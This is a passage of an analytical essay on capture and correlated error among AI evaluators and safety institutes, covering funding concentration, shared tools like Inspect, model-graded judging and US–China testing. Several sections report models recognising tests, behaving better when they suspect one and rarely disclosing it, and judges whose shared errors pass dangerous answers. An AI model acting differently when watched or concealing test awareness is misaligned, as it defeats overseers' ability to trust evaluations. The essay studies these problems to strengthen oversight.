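Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents appeared to be of lower quality. A single lenient decision among thousands attracts little notice, unlike a major court case.

Both incentives probably exist in AI. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards shows a skill that developers pay for, so the hope of a job may encourage harder testing. That hope is less likely to encourage an evaluator to conclude that the developer's safety measures are inadequate as a whole, since that conclusion depends more on judgement and could delay a product. Nobody has compared the findings of evaluators who later joined developers with those of evaluators who stayed. There are so few evaluators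 that such a study would be unlikely to detect any but a very large effect.

If the prospect of future jobs distorts specialists' judgement, it could do so in many countries at once, because the same few companies offer the best-paid work everywhere. Waiting periods and disclosure rules in one country would not protect the others.

### Shared beliefs about which dangers matter

Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva warn in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Kalkar and colleagues quote their description of "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often share professional and social networks and hold similar views about the nature of AI risk. Bogen and colleagues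 fear that this could produce a "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny.

People inside the field also describe it as close-knit. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, by a critic who shares many evaluators' fear of human extinction, presents Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute as parts of one social cluster. These informed observers' descriptions don't measure how similar evaluators' views are or how often a shared view has led to a mistake.

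A monoculture could in theory be harmful even if its members are good at their jobs. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, for example to screen job applicants, their decisions can get worse overall. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives when only one decision-maker uses it.

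Something similar can happen with experts who decide what to test. Suppose a new model has one serious danger, which could be any of five kinds, and each of ten institutes has time to test for two. If all ten follow an expert consensus that includes the right kind 80 per cent of the time, the network will test for the danger 80 per cent of the time. If each institute instead chose two kinds at random, it would test for the right kind only 40 per cent of the time, but at least one of the ten would do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

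This works only if one institute's finding is enough to prompt action. If six institutes had to find the danger before anyone acted, random choice would succeed about 17 per cent of the time and the consensus would do much better. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject most of the usual objections to a shared algorithm, but they accept that variety provides better information if the alternatives are about as good. For AI regulators, the equivalent would be experts as competent as the current ones but trained elsewhere and worried about different things.

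A shared belief usually leads to honest error, and it need not favour developers. The belief that AI could kill everyone, for example, is not good publicity for the companies building it. But some beliefs suit them better. Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Many people in the field sincerely agree, but a regulator that started from this view would rarely consider asking a developer to stop.

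The focus on catastrophes is harder to classify. Kalkar and colleagues, who want evaluators to cover everyday harms too, describe a draft bill from Anthropic. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic and its evaluators may honestly think such risks matter most, but the threshold would also protect the company from intervention over anything smaller.

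Evaluators have recognised part of the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each developer to admit several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements. This would help less if the organisations recruit from the same programme, because they could disagree about details and still overlook the same danger.

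### Personal ties

Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Christiano. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

METR's policy has staff write down conflicts of interest and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the details would trust the assessment materially less. AEF-1 covers shares in a developer held by an evaluator's spouse, but Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in its checklist would catch shares the evaluator had given to a sibling.

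The best evidence that personal ties are valuable comes from lobbying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so their clients had apparently been paying for the connection. This doesn't show that the senators changed their votes, and no comparable study exists for AI evaluators.

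AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. That explains why personal ties exist, but they can still do harm. A marriage or friendship usually affects one investigation, whereas a common training programme or job market affects many, so personal ties are a less likely cause of correlated capture unless many governments rely on the same investigation.

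### Where the money goes

Governments fund their own institutes, so private donors influence an institute mainly through the people it hires, the research its staff read and the evaluators it consults. Coefficient's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient gave MATS its first $250,000 in 2019. That year it also gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank where Hedley was a fellow. It was an early funder of the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and government agencies.

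The same donors also fund evaluation and journalism. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts about $25 million in grants from Coefficient to Redwood Research, which worked with METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the publication's primary funder. A young official could study at MATS, read the Georgetown centre's papers, consult Redwood and read Transformer, all of which these donors help fund.

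In its letter, Coefficient warns itself against treating grantees like subcontractors. But even if Coefficient does not tell them what to conclude, grantees that expect to need another grant have a reason to choose projects it will like. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project that Coefficient declined to fund, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant is not neutral, but grantees who still need the money are less free to complain.

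Such funding can vary widely from year to year. Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. These figures may overstate the fall, because American non-profits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Redwood also had reserves, although its assets dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years.

### How concentrated the funding is

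The main funders of AI safety gave about $554 million in 2025, according to rough estimates based mostly on public information. Coefficient gave $400 million of this, or 72 per cent. The estimated total for 2026 is $1.78 billion, with Coefficient's share estimated at $1 billion, or 56 per cent.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the shares:

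H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A single funder gives an index of 1, and ten equal funders give 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated a market with an index above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

| | Estimated giving | Coefficient's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
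| 2025 | $554 million | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026, as expected | $1,780 million | 56% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2026, if Coefficient gives no more than in 2025 | $1,180 million | 34% | 0.26 | 3.9 |

The last row is there because the $1 billion is uncertain. Coefficient gave just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and it warned in its March 2026 letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By May, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Coefficient job advertisement included a forecast of about $1 billion in grants for 2026. Funding would be highly concentrated in either case.

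The estimates count some money twice, because some funders give to others. For instance, Coefficient has supported BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own. The effect seems small, because leaving out BlueDot and two other funders that pass on donors' money would raise Coefficient's expected share for 2026 by about one percentage point.

More importantly, the figures cover all of AI safety, including much technical research. They do not show who pays for careers in AI governance, and they exclude government spending, such as the UK institute's budget of roughly $80 million a year. The index also does not measure the effective number of checks, because organisations that share a donor can reach opposite conclusions and people funded by different donors can all think alike.

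### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million to AI safety in 2025. Anthropic's announcement of the round lists several other investors who are now important donors, including Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures. Funders backed mainly by these four early investors provided about 86 per cent of estimated AI safety giving in 2025.

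Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic in 2021, has since moved his stake into a charitable vehicle, and Bak-Coleman expects defenders of the system to cite such transfers. A transfer removes the donor's personal gain, but a charity that still owns the shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Its grantees could therefore benefit from the success of a company they evaluate.

The OpenAI Foundation has even closer ties to a developer. It owns a large stake in OpenAI and appoints the company's board. It was expected to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, or 14 per cent of the estimated total, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the team responsible for these grants. An evaluator of OpenAI that accepted one would have much the same conflict of interest as if the company had paid it.

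Anthropic's founders could soon outspend every other AI safety donor. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which Transformer put at about $37.8 billion in total at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. If the founders gave just 1 per cent of that sum to AI safety each year, they would nearly match what Coefficient gave in 2025. The pledges name no recipients and nobody can enforce them, so the money may go elsewhere or arrive slowly.

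Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for organisations that might review the company. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. METR refuses money from developers, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter in practice. But Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts money from large developers. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on donations from developers' employees.

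Developers can also own part of an evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic has kept its stake, it could gain from a harsh report on its rival OpenAI, so a conflict of interest does not necessarily make an evaluator lenient. The announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

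### What donors and grantees can say in reply

Donors with stakes in AI companies also support those companies' critics. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Tallinn's priorities as a donor also include speed limits on AI development, legal liability and off-switches, which could all reduce the value of an investment in Anthropic.

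This is good evidence that a donor's shares do not prevent criticism. It doesn't show that they have no effect, because Anthropic still comes first in SaferAI's ratings and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic may well deserve first place, but readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether an organisation without these ties would have ranked it lower.

More seriously, some critics may never get funded. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to support the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. One refusal proves little, since a funder can reasonably doubt that a campaign will work. A better test would compare how Coefficient treats equally strong applications for and against tighter limits on developers, but outsiders cannot see the applications it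 rejects.

Donors can also reply that nobody else offered to pay. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and many of the people who now test AI models might otherwise have done other work. If it withdrew, governments would have fewer outside experts to consult and would depend more on the developers. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

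But new donors may not bring new judgement. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen people worldwide making grants in AI safety, many of them junior. A new foundation would probably hire some of them, and they would tend to fund people they already knew.

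## Shared tests, tools and standards

Institutes that hired from different places and had different funders could still make the same mistake if they all ran the same test. Governments now share testing software, written guidance and some test questions, and have tested models together three times.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's computers. It starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what the AI would add.

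Next, the testers need tasks. They might build practice networks with known weaknesses and hide a secret code in each. A language model only produces text, so they also need software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. They keep that computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the model should not be able to reach real systems.

A test is easy to score if the model either finds a secret code or doesn't. Scoring is harder if the model has to write a convincing phishing email, because there is no single right answer. Testers then often use a second language model to grade the first one's answer against a marking guide.

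Finally, the testers have to interpret the score. If the model breaks into 30 per cent of the practice networks, they still have to judge how well it would do against a real hospital's network with people defending it.

A mistake in any of these five parts can hide a danger. Suppose each part has a 5 per cent chance of hiding a particular danger, independently of the others. One institute then misses the danger about 23 per cent of the time. Two institutes that share no parts both miss it about 5 per cent of the time. If they share one part, this rises to 8 per cent, and if they share all five, the second institute adds nothing. The harm from sharing therefore depends on how many parts the institutes share and how error-prone those parts are.

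### Inspect and the software built on it

The UK institute released Inspect, its free, open-source testing software, in May 2024. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, hoped it could be "a building block for AI Safety Institutes", according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Inspect gives the model tasks and tools, applies the scoring and records what happened. The documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, also lists built-in support for grading by a second model.

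AISI reported in June 2026 that Apollo Research had abandoned its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR calls Inspect central to its evaluations and has built Hawk, its platform for large-scale testing, on top of it. METR released Hawk for others to use in the spring of 2026, and at least one government unit has adopted it. A government that chose Hawk to avoid depending on British software would probably still be running Inspect.

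Two institutes can use Inspect with different threat models, tasks and graders, which limits the risk of sharing it. They would still share any fault in the software itself, for instance if it cut off long answers or counted a broken tool as a failure by the model.

Ready-made tests are a bigger concern. A companion project to Inspect offers more than 200 of them, and an institute with 25 staff has good reason to use them. Developers can read them too, and a model that has trained on a public test may do better on it than on fresh questions. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is if the test measures good behaviour. In the second case, every institute that uses the test will get the same false reassurance.

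### What the network's guidance covers

*Best Practice*, the 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests graded by software or another model. It mainly addresses tests of what a model can do, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests instead of writing new ones.

Within those limits, the document advises evaluators to check that a test measures what they want to know. Evaluators often have to try different instructions to get a model's best performance. The document recommends using roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for this and keeping the rest for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune the instructions to the questions they report results on. It also advises them to keep full records and compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.

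The document does not cover how to build a new test or interpret a result. It also excludes tests of safeguards, AI agents and how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps people do harm. The AI Security Institute reports that members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. It also reports that they had not agreed by early 2026 whether an evaluation needs a threat model, partly because some evaluators only measure performance on public tests.

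The network has therefore standardised the middle of the process and left most of the beginning and end to its members. This limits how much the guidance can lead them to make similar errors. But it also means the guidance helps least with some of the most serious dangers, such as agents that escape human control.

Individual members have published essays on some of the open questions. France's institute recommends starting with a light test and going deeper only if it shows a sign of a problem. This is sensible for one institute with little money, but if ten institutes start with the same light test, none of them will investigate a danger that it misses.

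### Three joint testing exercises

The network has published results from three joint exercises. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three sets of standard questions, one of them in 14 languages. In February 2025 members tested two other openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and ran separate cybersecurity tests. The third exercise, in July 2025, did not include the United States and tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information.

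*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published reports to work out what each institute did in each exercise. Seven of the resulting 29 records contain no documented role, because the first report names only the three leading institutes. Thirteen of the other 22 show an institute running models.

| Institute | Exercises with a documented role | Led all or part | Ran models |
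|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own testing software, Moonshot, and supplied the scoring guides. Canada translated material, checked results and wrote analyses. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain which institutes ran models.

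Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles, and that the reports may not mention everything the two institutes did. But of the nine institutes named in the July 2025 exercise, six ran models, and some of those ran variations on tests that the leaders had designed, so the exercise involved fewer than nine separate tests.

The variations were still useful. France gave the automated grader different instructions, and South Korea varied the settings and size of the models. Australia was the only institute to run its own tests in both of the later exercises without leading. In May 2026 it agreed with the UK institute to collaborate on good practice and share findings, according to AISI. The agreement may well improve Australia's tests, but it could also make them more like Britain's.

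These exercises were trials of testing methods, and none was used to decide whether a developer could release a model. They show who depends on whose equipment, but not that this dependence has ever caused anyone to miss a danger.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo's experiment with o3 showed that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. This can distort the results of every institute that tests the model, even if they all follow the guidance perfectly.

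The UK's AISI published results of its pre-deployment testing in December 2026. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model may consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is, or acting differently because of it. Anthropic's analysis comes closer to measuring the effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside the model and had another model judge whether this awareness had affected a choice. The second model judged that it had in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier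 models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, other institutes cannot correct their own results.

Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites UK tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always express it. These tests differed too much to show a trend, but together they make a model's silence weak evidence that it was unaware of being tested.

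Common tests could make the problem worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects the common test 90 per cent of the time, ten institutes that use that test will all measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.1 per cent. An institute with a more realistic test, which the model suspects only 30 per cent of the time, would measure 0.7 per cent. The sevenfold difference would show that something was wrong, which the ten institutes could not discover by comparing results with each other.

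The network's guidance acknowledges this problem but can't solve it. It says evaluators should report any suspicion a model expresses that it is being tested, and discuss how this affects the result. It also warns that a model may be aware of the test without saying so, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. Ten institutes that follow this advice will still report the same misleading number, though with a caveat.

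### Models that grade other models

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so testers use language models as judges. The joint exercises checked some of the judges' grades against those of human reviewers. In February 2025, the judge disagreed with the reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu, at 15 per cent.

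Disagreement was higher in the July exercise, ranging from 15 to 41 per cent depending on which model did the judging. For most kinds of risk, it was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The two exercises used different tasks, so the higher rate does not show that the judges got worse. A disagreement rate of 41 per cent is too high to trust the automated grades on their own, even though human reviewers also make mistakes.

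If ten institutes used the same judge, they would all share its difficulty with Kiswahili. The Kenyan institute's staff can read the answers, but they did not control how the judge worked. India is not a member of the network, so no Indian institute helped check the grades for Hindi and Telugu.

Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

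*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that judges also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Neither study tested the judges that governments use, so neither shows how correlated those judges' errors are, but both are good evidence against assuming that the errors are independent.

Suppose each judge passes 20 per cent of dangerous answers. If nine judges err independently, a majority will pass about 2 per cent of them. If half of each judge's mistakes come from a cause that misleads all nine, such as a gap shared by their training data, a majority will pass about 10 per cent, and adding more judges will hardly reduce this.

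The network suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. High agreement would be reassuring only if their errors were independent. The network also recommends checking the judge against human grades, which is much more valuable because people are less likely to share the models' mistakes. AISI researchers did this with an automated monitor for cheating, comparing it with examples that people had found. They published its counts as lower bounds because it could still miss some cases.

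### How a shared error could become capture

Evaluation awareness and unreliable judges begin as honest errors, since a model can recognise a test and a judge can misread Kiswahili without anyone favouring a developer. But both errors can make a dangerous model look safe, so developers may have little reason to want an expensive correction. The errors would become capture if developers persuaded the network to leave them in its standards.

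Such influence could be hard to notice because the details are technical. A company might argue that institutes should ignore test awareness unless the model expresses it, which would benefit companies whose models don't express it. It might also propose checking judges only in English to save money. Either rule would look like a reasonable compromise, but if the network adopted it, testing would become weaker in ten jurisdictions at once.

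Industry already takes part in the network's discussions. The network's list of open questions came from talks between its members and AI companies, and industry leaders attended its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The network's guidance also builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency, so a company that influenced that document could affect the guidance without lobbying the other nine members. None of this shows that a company has skewed the guidance in its favour, and standards written without people who understand the models would probably be worse. But carmakers' influence over Europe's road test for diesel cars shows the danger of involving industry in setting standards.

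Under the guidance, evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's scores or other published results, and investigate large differences. This is a good way to find out whether a provider has supplied a faulty version of the model. But an evaluator who investigates only when the results differ will catch only the mistakes that make the developer look wrong, so over time independent results would drift towards the developer's. This would begin as honest error, and would become capture if developers came to rely on it to protect flattering scores.

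Developers also supply some of the tools. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that the UK institute had used an early version of Petri, Anthropic's software for auditing models, to build some of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code is public, so outsiders can check it for obvious favouritism. They would find it harder to notice if a developer's tool made some kinds of bad behaviour easier to look for than others.

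### Why institutes share methods anyway

Without common methods, institutes often cannot tell whether they disagree about a model or just tested it differently. The American and British institutes had this problem in 2024, when their results on o1 conflicted. If both had also run a small set of common tasks, they could have seen how much of the difference came from using different tasks.

Replication is another reason to share software. A second institute can repeat a test only if it knows the exact model version, settings, instructions and scoring. Common software records these in a form that others can read, which makes it easier to catch an institute that has made a mistake or softened a finding.

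Sharing also lets smaller countries take part. The UK institute has published an Engineering Playbook that describes its wider system, including how to contain risky tests, track costs and run large models. Few governments could build all of this alone. If they had to, the network might have two or three capable testers instead of ten, and it would be little, if any, more independent.

Open tools may also be more reliable than private ones because more people can find and fix their faults. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, though many may have added features instead of looking for errors. Inspect's licence allows anyone to use and extend it, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site on public-sector software.

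The history of open software gives mixed evidence on this point. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious fault in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the web used for encryption. The fault was about two years old by then. Anyone could have read the code, but nobody is known to have reported the fault earlier. When it became public, developers had a corrected version ready, and users everywhere could install it. As with the 737 MAX, having many parties involved seems to have helped more with correcting faults than with finding them.

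### What to share and what to vary

| Component | Best arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Records, reports and statistics | Share | Others can repeat and compare results |
| Testing software and sandboxes | Mostly share, but keep an alternative | Expensive to build, and faults affect everyone |
| Tasks | A small common set, plus private ones | Comparison needs the former, detection the latter |
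| Automated judges | Vary between institutes | Agreement between similar judges proves little |
| Threat models and interpretation | Vary | An omission here can make every later step useless |

A single alternative can remove much of the risk of shared software. Suppose an institute's own software has a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular danger, while shared software, which more people have tested, has a 2 per cent chance. Each institute would do better with the shared software, but if all ten institutes used it, there would be a 2 per cent chance that they all missed the danger. If one institute kept its own software and the faults were unrelated, that chance would fall to 0.2 per cent. Singapore's Moonshot could be this alternative, as long as other members keep the ability to use it.

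Private tasks are harder for a model to learn in advance, and each institute can base them on its own threat models. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible but withholding sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons. However, outsiders cannot find errors in private tasks, like the impossible one that the UK institute once set by accident. Two institutes could catch some of these errors by checking a few of each other's private tasks, without giving everyone the same test.

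Judges are the most difficult case, because the network's guidance asks evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and judges whenever they compare models. This is right within one institute, since changing the judge could make two equally dangerous models look different, but it would be a mistake to extend the rule to the whole network. Each institute can use one judge for all the models it tests, but a different judge from the other institutes, and have people check a sample of the grades in every language. The institutes' scores would then be a little harder to compare, but a difference between them could reveal a mistake that a shared judge would hide.

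## Whether rivalry between states makes their regulators independent

Most members of the international network are allies, which is partly why they share software, tests and access so readily. China hosts the other large group of leading AI developers and is not a member. Its government has no reason to protect OpenAI or Anthropic, its officials are unlikely to take jobs at either company, and a scandal about an American model would help Chinese developers. If American companies captured every regulator in the network, a Chinese regulator could still warn the public about American models, and an American regulator could do the same for Chinese models.

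One regulator of this kind could greatly reduce the chance that all of them are captured. In the earlier example, shielding one of the ten regulators from the shared cause cut that chance from 5 to 1 per cent.

Evidence from other industries only partly supports the idea that rivalry between states makes their regulators independent. American regulators pursued Volkswagen over its diesel emissions while European regulators kept approving its cars. But European regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, a rival to Airbus's planes, relying on American assurances.

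### What three pairs of governments share

| | US and UK | US and EU | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The same American companies | The same American companies, plus smaller European ones | Separate national companies |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary for both, and Washington interrupted Britain's in 2026 | Voluntary in the US, a legal power in the EU | Almost none to each other's |
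| Outside evaluators | METR works with both | METR works with both | None known to work for both |
| Staff | Both have hired from the same small field | Little public information | Separate, with some contact through research |
| Funders | Their own governments, plus private donors behind METR | Their own governments, plus private donors behind METR | Their own governments |
| Methods | Inspect, joint tests and the network's guidance | Joint exercises and the network's guidance | Public tests and similar lists of risks |
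| Legal aims | Voluntary testing, with a focus on national security | American leadership against binding duties on developers | American leadership against Chinese security and control of content |

The American and European bodies have conflicting aims. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the American body's mandate, which includes representing US interests "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". American companies might well describe the EU AI Office's work that way. But the two bodies rely on many of the same evaluators and methods, so they can overlook the same danger even when their governments disagree about whether to regulate a company.

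### How China checks its own models

China has legal powers over developers that Britain lacks. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. Inspectors can require providers to explain their training data and algorithms and to give technical help. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend the service.

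Providers do much of the testing themselves. Under the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which supports the measures, they assess their own services and submit a report when they file. The document focuses on 29 types of risk from illegal or unhealthy content. The first duties in the measures are likewise to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion.

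The measures exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A developer could therefore run a dangerous AI agent inside its own laboratory without filing anything. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview in which the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

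Chinese state-linked bodies have begun to address more extreme risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, reports two changes in early 2026. The China Academy of Information Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the benchmark's risks. TC260, China's main AI standards body, set up a working group on AI safety, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a security evaluation centre.

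China has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, called CnAISDA. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect its handling of domestic difficulties and geopolitical tension to influence discussion of frontier risks in China and abroad.

These bodies are close to the industry they assess. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group, directs Shanghai AI Lab, which builds its own models. Companies register for CAICT's tests and receive certificates, and CAICT publishes most results without naming the models. CAICT may therefore depend on companies' goodwill, much as the UK institute does.

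Chinese specialists also borrow from international research. They are drafting a security standard for the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's method for connecting AI models to other software. A Concordia researcher helped write an international index of AI agents, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, spoke at Concordia's 2026 forum in Shanghai. Western institutes also study the risks that CAICT added. This borrowing probably improves Chinese testing, but testers in both countries could miss a danger that the shared literature leaves out.

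### American verdicts on Chinese models

The American body, called CAISI until autumn 2026, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* describes the first, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and measured how often its answers in four languages matched Communist Party talking points.

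| Published | Model | Main finding on capability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind American models on nearly every benchmark | Higher cost, weaker security, and party narratives four times as often |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mixed scores against American models | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
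| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than a similar American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Similar to an American model from December 2025 | Resisted public hijacking attacks, but helped to develop cyberattacks |
| July 2026, with the UK | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Well behind the best American models at cyberattacks | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |

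To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimated each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the pattern of successes. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. On this scale, V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched American models only two months older.

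The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. V4 Pro may have learned from public questions during training, or the public test may be too easy to separate good models.

DeepSeek and the US government each had an interest in the outcome of CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4 Pro was relatively cheap, although it had criticised DeepSeek's costs the year before. These are good reasons to doubt that CAISI only looked for bad news.

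The comparison of safeguards in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is harder to judge, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, while the American models had their developers' extra filters switched on. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for judging misuse by a criminal who downloads the weights, but less fair for a business choosing between two online services.

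### Whether other countries agree

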